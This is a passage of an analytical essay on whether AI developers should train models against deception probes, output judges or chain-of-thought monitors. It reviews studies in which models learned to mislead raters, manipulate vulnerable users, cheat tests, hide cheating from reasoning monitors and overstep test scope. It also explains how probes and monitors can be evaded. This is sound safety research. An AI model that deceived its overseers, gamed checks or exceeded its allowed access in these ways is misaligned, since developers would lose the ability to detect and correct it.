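Here $r$ is the reward model's score and $D$ is the score of a probe attached to the model in training. The vectors $h$ and $a$ are activations, the other letters are learned coefficients, and $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. Using a late layer or a middle one, as the commenter says, probably makes little difference. The source of the activations matters more. The reward model computes its score from its own activations as it processes the text, whereas the probe uses the activations of the model it is judging.

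RLHF keeps $\phi$ fixed while it changes $\theta$. Because $\theta$ does not appear in the formula for $r$, the model can change its score only by writing a different response. With a probe, $\theta$ matters in two ways, as the gradient of the average probe score shows:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[D] = \sum_y D\,\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y|x) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\,\nabla_\theta D$$

The first sum describes changes in how likely the model is to write each response. The second sum describes changes in the score the same text receives, and it is zero for a reward model.

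Suppose a coding model falsely writes "all tests pass". A fixed reward model gives that response to that prompt the same score throughout training. A probe's score for the same text could fall from 0.9 to 0.3 because the model's activations on it have changed. Using the probe's score only as a reward leaves out the second sum, though updates to $\theta$ can still shift the activations as a side effect.

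A reward model scores text, so a model has to write something different to get past it, and people can read what it writes. They may still be deceived, but the evidence is in the text. Probes read activations instead, and in years of RLHF against reward models, the policy could not lower a detector's score by changing its activations alone. The lack of a disaster for interpretability so far is therefore weak evidence that training on probes would be safe.

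A developer could give a probe the same protection by running each finished response through a frozen copy of the original model and reading the copy's activations. The model in training could then evade the probe only by changing its text. But the copy receives only the text. If the trained model internally represented a claim as false without revealing this in its text, the copy's activations might contain no trace of it. Detecting such hidden information is one of the main reasons for using a probe.

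When a model learns to exploit a reward model's errors, developers can collect new comparisons from human raters and retrain the reward model. This corrects the mistakes that raters can recognise. If an answer fools the raters, the retrained reward model will learn to prefer it too.

### What RLHF has done to models

There is good evidence that training on human approval can teach a system to mislead people. In a 2017 case that Wentworth cites, a network learned to hold a simulated hand in front of a ball so that human observers thought it had grasped the ball. The network was far too simple to plan a deception, but training reinforced the behaviour because it earned approval.

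*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF made a model better at convincing people its answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. People had between three and ten minutes to judge the model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After RLHF, their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Probing, which can detect deception that researchers have planted, did not generalize to this unplanned kind. This is a problem for Schoen's position, because the detector failed even though nobody had trained against it.

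*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. Using a judge model to filter out bad responses during training helped in some settings. In others it led to subtler manipulation, as the concealment argument predicts.

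Both experiments used models much weaker than those of late 2026, and Wen and colleagues gave their judges little time. More recent reports suggest that the problem has persisted as models have improved. Paul Christiano, who co-invented RLHF, thinks current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them, according to the introduction to Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. RLHF is only part of the cause, because models now also learn from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

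*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's list of everyday failures in current models. Models oversell incomplete work, play down problems, make failures less obvious and mention obvious flaws only when asked. A rater who saw only the final report might well reward all of these habits. The essay accepts that these failures are systematic, but its author still thinks current models are helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts. He counts this as evidence that training on proxies has worked well so far, and expects that training away the remaining faults is more likely to produce real alignment than hidden scheming.

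Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also considers most current language models "pretty well aligned", but he is less hopeful about later ones and remains very worried about them (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025). His largest concern is reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, where acquiring resources or power may help a model succeed. In early 2024 he gave a 20% to 25% chance that such training would cause a catastrophic problem, and nearly two years later his view of that risk had hardly changed. On his view, the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence that RLHF would keep models aligned under such training.

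Good behaviour is also hard to interpret when training has rewarded the appearance of it. The blogger nostalgebraist raised this problem about the safety document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4. He doubted that the model was dangerous, but wondered whether a deceptive, misaligned model would have produced the same observations. If it would, the observations cannot distinguish an aligned model from a deceptive one. Developers therefore need tests that a deceptive model would probably fail.

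Some bad behaviour has been easy to observe. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses in its general releases.

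Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The test instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration made this untrue. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. These cases count against the claim that current models reliably stay within their limits. They are much weaker evidence of scheming, because a model can overstep its task without hiding anything, and these models had false information about their environment.

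Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Its reasons include experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training and the results of its alignment assessment. The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

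METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this case in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there was one. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change.

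The argument depends on the claim that RLHF is acceptable, which METR's judgement weakens. If catastrophe is unlikely mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to cause one, their safety record does not show that RLHF gave them good aims. A developer can still reasonably use RLHF on such models, particularly with other detectors in reserve. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, the developer would need separate evidence that the training had removed the dangerous behaviour and not just the signs that raters notice.

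## How detecting thoughts differs from detecting behaviour

A model's activations and written reasoning are the most natural places to look for evidence, separate from its behaviour, that training has removed a dangerous tendency, so many researchers want to keep both out of training. Four differences between internals and behaviour might justify this, though each has exceptions. People want good behaviour for its own sake, whereas a clean probe reading matters only as evidence. Activations can change while the output stays the same. They also come before the output they produce, so developers can check them when the output is misleading. Finally, developers can draw different conclusions about a model from a transcript than from a probe reading.

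### Wanting good behaviour for itself

If training makes a coding model report its test results truthfully, its users benefit even if nobody knows why the model does it. A low score on a deception probe has no such direct benefit. It is useful only while it correlates with honesty, and a developer who breaks that correlation loses the detector without gaining anything. Penalising bad behaviour therefore seems safer than training against a probe, because it usually delivers at least some of what people wanted.

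However, developers see behaviour only in the situations they train or test on. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 test conversations, and real use is just like the tests, the developer can be about 95% confident that the model misbehaves in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. That limit doesn't apply to situations the tests left out, such as the first time the model controls a company's payments with nobody watching. In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, Kokotajlo points out that good behaviour in training is itself only a proxy for good behaviour in the high-stakes situations people care about.

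The models in OpenAI's scheming experiment also behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. Anyone who relies on such tests has to trust that models cannot game them, as the research group FAR.AI notes in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*.

How much this difference matters depends on the fault. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, observe that researchers can readily measure flattery in a chatbot's answers and can probably reduce it with ordinary training. A model that deceives people strategically might try to subvert the same methods. Behaviour in training is therefore close to a direct sample of how much a model flatters, but it is only indirect evidence, like a probe reading, of whether the model would commit a rare, catastrophic betrayal.

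### How freely outputs and activations can change

A network could multiply its input by 2 and then by 3, so that 5 becomes 10 and then 30. A second network could multiply by 3 and then by 2, so that 5 becomes 15 and then 30. The two networks always give the same output, so testing outputs cannot distinguish them. But for an input of 5, a detector that raises an alarm when the middle value exceeds 12 would flag only the second.

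The same thing happens with long lists of numbers. If $A$ and $B$ are the weights of two successive layers and $M$ is any invertible matrix, then

$$y = BAx = (BM^{-1})(MA)x$$

The activations between the layers change from $Ax$ to $MAx$, and the output $y$ stays the same. A probe built for the old activations may fail, but one with suitably adjusted coefficients would give exactly the old scores, because the new activations encode the same information differently.

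*Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses networks of this kind, called deep linear networks. Many settings of the weights achieve the lowest possible error, but they differ in how sensitive they are to noise and in what a linear decoder, such as a simple probe, can read from the middle layers. Requiring the network to tolerate small disturbances therefore rules out some of these settings.

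Systems that perform equally well can work differently inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares a system of four units that each read the other three with a system of four units in a one-way chain. After two steps, both pass on the input bit correctly about 58% of the time, whatever state they started in. But a measure of how far the units work as an integrated whole gives 0.28 bits for the first system and zero for the chain.

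These are small constructed examples, but trained networks show something similar. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), researchers took 20 pairs of networks, each pair made up of two networks with different training histories, and gave both the same further training. After 10,000 updates, accuracy within a pair differed by only about a quarter of a percentage point on average, while a measure of the internal difference left by their histories stayed clearly above zero. The paired networks still disagreed on 2.7% of individual predictions, so their behaviour had not quite converged either.

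The worry about training against detectors is that the task constrains a model's output but not its activations. A coding model that changes its program much will fail the tests, but if its activations shift, later layers can often compensate. The blogger williawa, in *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"*, expects training to fail for this reason when developers add a probe's score directly to the loss. Reward hacking probably depends on circuits spread across the whole model, whereas the probe reads a single direction in the activations. Gradient descent can make a small change to one representation much more easily than it can rebuild large circuits.

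The contrast is weaker for a model that lies consistently, because it has to keep track of what is true and what it has told people, and some trace of this should remain in its activations. Anthropic relied on a similar idea when it built probes for sleeper agents, models that behave well until a trigger appears. It suggested that it might be very hard for a deceptive model to avoid "thinking" about deception. It is much easier for a model to move such a trace elsewhere in its activations than to do without it.

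A task can also constrain a model's outputs less than it seems to. A requirement to pass tests tightly constrains a program, but barely constrains the report that accompanies it. Smith and colleagues discuss a case where the task left a model's wording almost as free as a middle layer. The model summarised loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, and a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically, which kept the reward high and avoided the monitor's penalty.

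### What developers can still check

Schoen defends output training by appealing to causal order, in which activations produce the written reasoning and the reasoning leads to the answer. Once a model has been trained on its activations, there is little further upstream to examine except the weights and the training data, and both are much harder to interpret.

Anthropic's experiments showed that ordinary safety training does not reliably correct deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. The company then built probes that detect sleeper agents from linear features of their activations, hoping to avoid relying on the models' deceptive outputs at all.

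A language model's activations produce its text, but the model reads that text as it writes, so each sentence of reasoning affects the activations behind the next one. Activations also span many layers, so a developer who trains against a probe in layer 20 can still probe the 19 layers before it. Whether a probe in layer 10 would then provide new information depends on how closely its errors match those of the first probe.

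*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes ordering detectors by timescale instead. A probe covers part of a forward pass, the single computation that produces one token. A monitor that reads the chain of thought covers a longer stretch, and a judge of the final answer covers the whole response. At the far end, people could examine whether an agent's behaviour and its results look good over months of real use. On this ordering, training on activations leaves many checks available:

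| Developers train on | Available upstream | Available over longer periods |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Weights and training data | Reasoning, answers, months of results |
| Written reasoning | Activations | Answers, months of results |
| Final answers | Activations, reasoning | Months of results |
| Months of results | Activations, reasoning, single answers | Nothing longer |

The essay questions whether training on short-timescale detectors is always bad, because longer-term detectors may still work. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model only against a monitor of its reasoning, and a check on its output remained useful.

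Detecting behaviour and detecting thoughts suit different faults. Months of results will show whether a coding agent oversells its work, because users eventually find the bugs, and developers can then correct the model. Results are a poor check on a schemer that behaves well until it has one good opportunity, because once it has acted, correcting the model may be impossible. An activation detector can provide evidence before the harm happens, so losing one matters most where mistakes are irreversible.

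### Why a transcript cannot establish intent

Suppose two models get the same question wrong in a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge. One lacks the knowledge to answer correctly, while the other has it but answers wrongly on purpose to look less capable. If both write the same words, no detector that reads only those words can tell the models apart, because intent depends on the model that wrote the transcript as well as on the transcript itself.

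To establish intent, researchers need to know what the model would have done in other circumstances. Smith and colleagues compare a bluffing poker player with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner clearly doubts it, that suggests habit, because a dog trying to change its owner's beliefs would probably try something else. Researchers can run similar experiments on a language model by changing what its prompt implies and checking whether its answers change.

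Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a prompt that it was Qwen, a Chinese model, and it kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning. They concluded that the prompt had probably changed what the model believed, in which case "I am Qwen" was false but not a lie. By contrast, in scenarios from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a simple request to stop roleplaying almost always made the model return to its real identity. A detector that compared each statement with the facts would treat both cases the same way.

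Another example involved Gemma, a smaller Google model. The user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that a correct answer would help to create a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma often gave a wrong letter, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A reader who saw only the letter might suspect ignorance or deceit, but the added sentence makes it much less likely that Gemma was trying to deceive the user.

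Smith and colleagues argue that behavioural tests, and not only probes, could detect intent. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that assuming the belief helps to predict what the system does. On this view, facts about intent ultimately depend on how the system would behave across many situations, including some that never arise. A probe may be a quick way to find such facts, but in principle enough experiments could find them too. Other philosophers hold that a belief requires some internal structure that represents it. If they are right, internal evidence bears on intent more directly than behaviour does.

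A model could also behave deceptively without any internal representation of deception for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored responses. Some of the responses might look strategically deceptive, but nothing in the table would mark them as such. A more realistic case is a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to let another attack. The program may find each of these moves through general search, without any part of it representing discovered attacks. Deception in a language model could similarly be a pattern in its behaviour that nothing inside the model represents.

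Even when a probe works, it may measure something other than misconduct. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that one type of probe detected whether a model was under instructions to deceive. It fired even when the model's answer was correct, and it could not distinguish successful from failed deception. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, studied political censorship in nine open-weight models from five laboratories. He argues that alignment often operates in the routing between recognising a concept and acting on it, so tests that measure only recognition miss it. A model that refuses to write a phishing email presumably has to recognise the deception in the request, so penalising every internal sign of deception could make the model worse at refusing.

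Reading activations may also add less than people hope. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents with tools for reading activations were no better at predicting how changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour than agents that only read the transcript. This is evidence against today's tools as general explanations of behaviour, but weaker evidence about their value against a model that hides what it is doing, because the transcript is then the part most likely to mislead.

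### Which evidence persuades outsiders

If a deception probe fires whenever researchers offer a model a fake chance to escape, but the model never takes it, the researchers may be alarmed. To share their alarm, a board member or regulator would have to trust the probe, the people who built it and their interpretation of the result. A log of the model copying its own weights to an outside server would need much less explanation.

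Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade people to take costly steps such as withdrawing the model. According to the essay, even a method with very strong theoretical and experimental support would probably not persuade people who cannot understand what is wrong with the model's actions. Evidence from internals might suffice if it also predicted the model's visible behaviour well.

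A model's internals can still help in other ways. Researchers might use them to find a prompt on which the model does something obviously terrible, though they have to limit the search, since enough effort might make any model look misaligned. If a model has sabotaged some research, its activations could help show whether it did so on purpose. Staff who trust a probe can tighten their precautions, and a company could commit in advance to act on a certain probe reading.

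This complicates the usual advice to train on behaviour and save the model's internals for checking. If output training removes every blatant act and leaves only subtle ones, the developer may still have a working probe but lose the evidence that would convince others. However, the problem is partly one of communication. One reader of the Redwood essay took it as a challenge to explain probe results clearly enough for decision-makers to understand.

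### Two detectors that each miss a tenth

Suppose a model commits 1,000 acts of misconduct. One detector reads its outputs and another reads its activations. Each misses 10% of the acts, independently of the other, so 10 acts escape both. Suppose also that training the model against a detector replaces eight of every nine acts it flags with good behaviour, while the ninth continues in a form it misses.

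| Developers train on | Misconduct left | Found by the held-out detector | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output detector | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| The activation detector | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Both detectors | 120 | No detector held out | 120 |

In the first row, the output detector missed 100 acts from the start and misses another 100 as a result of training. The activation detector still catches 90% of these 200. The second row is the same with the detectors' roles reversed. On these assumptions, it makes no difference which detector the developers train on, as long as they keep the other one out of training.

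Real developers already train on outputs, though, so one who adds a penalty on activations moves roughly from the first row to the third. That leaves fewer acts of misconduct, but the remaining 120 all pass both detectors. A developer who would investigate and fix the 180 acts in the first row should prefer to keep the activation detector out of training. One who would release the model regardless might do better with the third row.

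The figures in the table depend on the two detectors tending to miss different acts. If 50 of the original acts had escaped both detectors, instead of 10, about 56 acts would go unfound in each of the first two rows. The two rows would still match, because an act that escapes both detectors does so whichever one the developers use for training.

It also assumes that hiding from one detector leaves the other unaffected. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, the study in which Taufeeque and colleagues trained coding models against deception probes, distinguishes two ways of escaping a probe. If only the activations change, readers see the same output as before. If the model instead writes different text that doesn't trigger the probe, such as an elaborate justification for cheating, that text may also mislead readers. The reverse can also happen, since the same researchers found that probes failed after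 training that had never used them. Only experiments can show which effect is larger.

Whether developers train against a detector of thoughts or of behaviour, they still have other checks, including the model's written reasoning. If they trained against a probe that reads the model's activations, they may also be able to build a new one. After training against both kinds of detector, they can still put the model in unfamiliar situations and compare what it does, or wait for long-term results. These last two checks are slower, and a model that recognises tests could undermine the comparison.

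### Self-reports and last-layer probes

Some detectors are hard to classify as detecting either thoughts or behaviour. Suppose developers ask a model whether it broke any rules during a task. Its answer is behaviour, and people value an honest answer for its own sake. But the developers ask mainly to get evidence about what the model knows or wants.

Such answers can be very informative. In an Anthropic study of hidden objectives, researchers taught a model that reward models make 52 particular errors and trained it to exploit 47 of them. When asked, the model readily reported a goal of getting high scores from reward models. That goal would have been hard to infer from any one of its ordinary answers.

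A self-report is also as easy to change as an activation. After the same misconduct, a model can answer "yes" or "no" without affecting how well it did the earlier task. Penalising admissions would therefore be one of the surest ways to lose self-reports as a detector, even though it is training on plain text. Developers could reward accurate admissions instead, but only where they already know the truth. Smith and colleagues add that questioning is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie, which is when it matters most.

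A probe on the last layer is the opposite case. It reads activations, but those activations are tied very closely to the output. A language model turns its last-layer activations $h$ into a score for every possible next token:

$$s = \Lambda h$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the readout matrix, with one row per token. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) proved that, under standard assumptions, if two models give identical scores on every input, their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible change of coordinates. Any linear probe on one model's last layer therefore has an exact counterpart on the other's. The theorem does not guarantee this for earlier layers.

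It follows that if training leaves both the readout matrix and all the scores unchanged, the last-layer activations cannot change at all. The assumptions also make $\Lambda$ rich enough that its rows can be combined to form any probe direction $w$. So for some list of weights $v$,

$$w \cdot h = v \cdot \Lambda h = v \cdot s$$

A linear probe on the last layer outputs a weighted sum of the model's scores for possible next tokens, so in effect it measures behaviour, including the words the model might have written but didn't.

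A task usually rewards the text the model produces and doesn't fix the score of every word it could have written instead. If a model writes "yes" 99% of the time, training can redistribute the remaining 1% among other words with almost no effect on the model's success, and this may change the probe's reading. A last-layer probe is therefore harder to shift without hurting task performance than a probe in the middle of the network, but easier to shift than a program that has to pass a test.

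### Principle and fact

Two of the differences hold for any network. First, a single transcript can't establish intent, because the same words can come from deceit or error. Second, people want some behaviour for its own sake, but they want a low probe score only as evidence about the model. This gives training on outputs an advantage over training against probes, but only for behaviour that developers can observe.

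The other differences depend on how networks work and how developers train them. Networks with different internals can provably produce the same output, but training will not necessarily produce a disguise before it produces good behaviour. Activations always come before the words they produce, but they may not stay readable after years of training on outputs. Whether a probe reading persuades a regulator depends on people as much as on networks, and may change as probes build up a record of correct warnings.

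Whether developers train on a signal should depend on how easily a model could change that signal without changing its conduct, and on what developers could still use to catch the model if it did. A rule that allowed training on behaviour but never on internals would draw the line in the wrong place, as the self-report and the last-layer probe show. A model could usually change a mid-layer probe's reading easily without changing its conduct. On the second criterion, mid-layer probes deserve extra protection mainly because developers have already used so much of their behavioural evidence for training, which leaves them less to catch the model with.

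## Training on the chain of thought

A model generates its chain of thought and its answer with the same weights, so developers can score and train on both. But the chain of thought is also evidence of how the model reached its answer. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitoring the reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and final outputs alone.

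Models are also worse at controlling their reasoning than their answers, at least on request. Researchers at OpenAI and three universities instructed models to reason in particular ways, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. When the instructions applied to the final answer, the same models succeeded between 38% and 69% of the time. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presents this limitation as reassuring, since a model that cannot control its reasoning will have difficulty disguising it from a monitor. However, the researchers tested only prompting, and training changes the weights, so it may instil a habit that the model could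 not adopt on request.

### The convention against training on reasoning

OpenAI reported in 2025 that models can learn to hide their intent while continuing to misbehave when training penalises bad thoughts in their reasoning. Its researchers recommended against strong training pressure on the reasoning of frontier models, and proposed training only against monitors that see the output. The convention is now that developers may read a model's reasoning to monitor it, but should not directly reward or penalise the reasoning.

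*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitorability a "fragile" opportunity for safety. The paper does not commit those companies to anything, but Anthropic (2025), in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, described refraining from training on the chain of thought as a continuing practice. In April 2026, in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it does not train against any monitoring of reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. One was a software error. The other was that Anthropic selected some of the examples for the new model to imitate using filters that could read the reasoning in transcripts from earlier models.

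It is unclear whether the convention covers imitation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which one copy of a model receives safety rules and reasons about them, and another copy learns to reproduce the reasoning and the answer without seeing the rules. In the original version, the judge in the later reinforcement learning did not see the reasoning. The essay argues that the imitation stage is probably fine, because the reasoning and the answer follow the same rules and the model has little freedom to invent a hidden way of reasoning. Bronson Schoen regards the method as optimising the chain of thought, and objects that OpenAI has not shown it avoids obfuscation.

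### How training on answers changes the reasoning

Even when no grader reads the reasoning, reinforcement learning changes it. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ the reasoning and $o$ the answer. If the reward depends only on the answer, the usual update follows

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[A(o)\big(\nabla\log\pi(z|x) + \nabla\log\pi(o|x,z)\big)\Big]$$

where $A(o)$ is how far the answer's reward exceeded the average for that prompt. The second term in the inner brackets makes a well-rewarded answer more likely to follow the same reasoning. The first makes the reasoning itself more likely.

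*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, an ICLR 2026 paper, describes two ways in which training on a model's outputs can hide misbehaviour. One is generalisation. Suppose a monitor checks only a coding model's final report and penalises reports that look suspicious. The model learns to write safe-looking reports, and because the same weights produce its reasoning, it may learn to write safe-looking reasoning too. This could happen even if the penalty were never applied to the reasoning tokens directly.

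The other mechanism works through the first term. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking report more likely. Suppose a model cheats in every attempt, and its report gets past the monitor 50% of the time when its reasoning mentions the cheating and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If passing earns 1 point, failing earns 0, and the two kinds of reasoning are equally common, the average reward is 0.7. Training then reinforces the reasoning that omits the cheating, which earns 0.2 more than average, and weakens the reasoning that mentions it, which earns 0.2 less, without changing the cheating itself.

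The paper introduces two mitigations for these problems and reports that they achieve a Pareto improvement over ordinary training, meaning that developers can improve monitorability or task performance without reducing the other. The formula suggests two interventions. Leaving the monitor's penalty out of the first term would stop the penalty from directly reinforcing silent reasoning. Using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer would stop training for presentable answers from changing the weights that produce the reasoning.

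These mechanisms weaken Schoen's defence of training on behaviour. He would keep the reasoning monitor out of training, but training can still make the monitor less accurate, as it did with the deception probes in Taufeeque and colleagues' experiment.

The reasoning can also become uninformative when no monitor of any kind affects the reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting point. One model in each pair earned reward for doing what the prompt asked, and the other earned reward for something else. They used three tasks:

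- **Length:** the prompt set a word limit, and the flawed reward favoured answers that exceeded it.
- **Judging:** the model scored two responses that people had rated as equally good, and the flawed reward favoured the one from Google's Gemini over the one from Claude.
- **Coding:** the prompt asked for a correct program, and the flawed reward favoured programs that passed some of ten tests but failed at least one.

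Across three open-weight models, the versions with the flawed reward exploited it in 87% of responses on average, while the control versions produced such responses 5% of the time. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the exploits. In the length task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit, then wrote answers up to three times as long as it allowed.

Yan and Hewitt's explanation is that the models reason mainly about what the prompt asks for but still learn to produce what the reward favours. This looks more like habit than concealment, since a model can write too much without planning to. Anthropic has little confidence that any frontier model's reasoning gives a complete picture of how it reached its answer. But it says that if information is missing from Mythos Preview's reasoning text, the model probably can't use that text to work through the information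 step by step. A monitor should therefore fail to detect simple bad habits before it fails to detect elaborate schemes, which depend more on step-by-step reasoning. This may not hold for models that do more of their thinking outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use such a technique, called recurrent depth.

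Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy that does not require developers to know what is wrong with the reward. They showed a language model a range of responses with their rewards, and asked it to infer what the reward favoured. They kept the description that most helped an untrained model score well, then added it to the prompts during training. The models began to discuss the real reward in their reasoning; one wrote "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 42 or 24 percentage points on average, depending on the measure. The method exposes the exploit but does not remove the incentive for it, so developers would still have to fix the reward.

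### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, took a different approach and rewarded the reasoning directly. They used conditional mutual information, which measures how much the reasoning helps to predict the answer beyond what the prompt already reveals:

$$I(O;Z|X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(o|x,z)}{\pi(o|x)}\right]$$

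If an answer has a probability of 20% given the prompt alone and 80% given the prompt and the reasoning, that case contributes $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A case where the reasoning doesn't change the answer's probability contributes zero.

A monitor usually checks one attribute of the answer, $Y$, such as whether it cheats. Anwar and colleagues proved that reading the reasoning can improve the accuracy of the best possible monitor by at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z|X)}$, where $I(Y;Z|X)$ is the information that the reasoning $Z$ adds about $Y$ once the prompt $X$ is known. If that information is 0.02, for example, the gain is at most 20 percentage points. Reasoning can't add more information about $Y$ than about the whole answer, so reasoning unrelated to the answer is useless to a monitor. But reasoning can predict an answer well without helping the monitor, because it might determine a program's layout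 and variable names but reveal nothing about whether the program cheats.

The researchers tested the idea in three main environments, each with a loophole. In simple Python problems, the reward depended on two tests the model could see, while a hidden third test showed whether the program worked more generally. In difficult maths problems, the grader accepted the correct answer or any negative number. In the third task, a model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and earned reward if the result compiled, even if it was trivial. The models were versions of Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. To make sure the models explored the loopholes, the researchers first trained the Python model on a few examples of cheating and put hints in the maths prompt, so the results don't show how often models would discover such loopholes on their own.

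When the models were trained with only the task reward, a monitor that read their reasoning became much less accurate in the maths and Lean environments. The models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning, including correct intermediate steps, and then gave an answer that used the loophole.

The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged to be free of cheating. This made the monitor even less accurate in all three environments. In the Python environment, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then learned to disguise its reasoning and went back to cheating. A developer who stopped training at step 400 would have concluded that the added reward reduced cheating.

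Finally, they added the mutual-information term. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 chains of thought and answers. The researchers compared the probability of each answer given its own chain of thought with its average probability given all 16. They adjusted the result for the length of the answer, scaled and capped it, and added it to the reward. The method needed no labels showing which answers cheated. Cheating disappeared during training in the Python environment, fell substantially but not completely in Lean, and never emerged in the maths environment.

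The combination probably works because each extra reward discourages a kind of cheating that the other misses. A model that works honestly can earn both, but one that cheats openly loses the monitor's reward, and one that cheats after innocent-looking reasoning tends to lose the information reward, because its reasoning doesn't predict its answer.

A separate judge scored how fully the reasoning covered the steps to the answer, from 0 to 4:

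| Reward | Python | Maths | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Task and monitor | 1.7 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Task, monitor and information | 2.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

In the maths environment, training with the monitor's reward raised this score from 2.1 to 3.3 but made the monitor less accurate, so detailed reasoning can still mislead the reader.

A model could exploit the information term by copying its answer into its reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, on science questions, with prompts that revealed how the reward worked. The share of chains of thought with at least two copies of the answer rose from 4% under an ordinary prompt to 55% under one of these prompts and 26% under the other. A judge found explicit attempts to exploit the reward in only about 1% of cases, and the copying had little effect on the reward. The researchers concluded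 that current models don't seem to exploit the reward much. But the model clearly reasoned differently when told how the reward worked, which is a reason to repeat the test with more capable models.

A follow-up paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), proposed using this reward in a separate stage of training. In three test models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability. The researchers present it as an addition to the practice of protecting the reasoning from direct pressure, although it does not strictly follow that practice.

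### Which rewards for reasoning conflict with the task

Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to predict when training on reasoning is harmful. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* reproduces their summary. They split the reward into a term that depends on the answer and a term that depends on the reasoning, then classify the two terms as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned before training. Conflicting terms should make the reasoning less monitorable, orthogonal terms should not affect its monitorability, and aligned terms should improve it. In their experiments, conflicting terms did reduce monitorability, and models also had difficulty optimising them.

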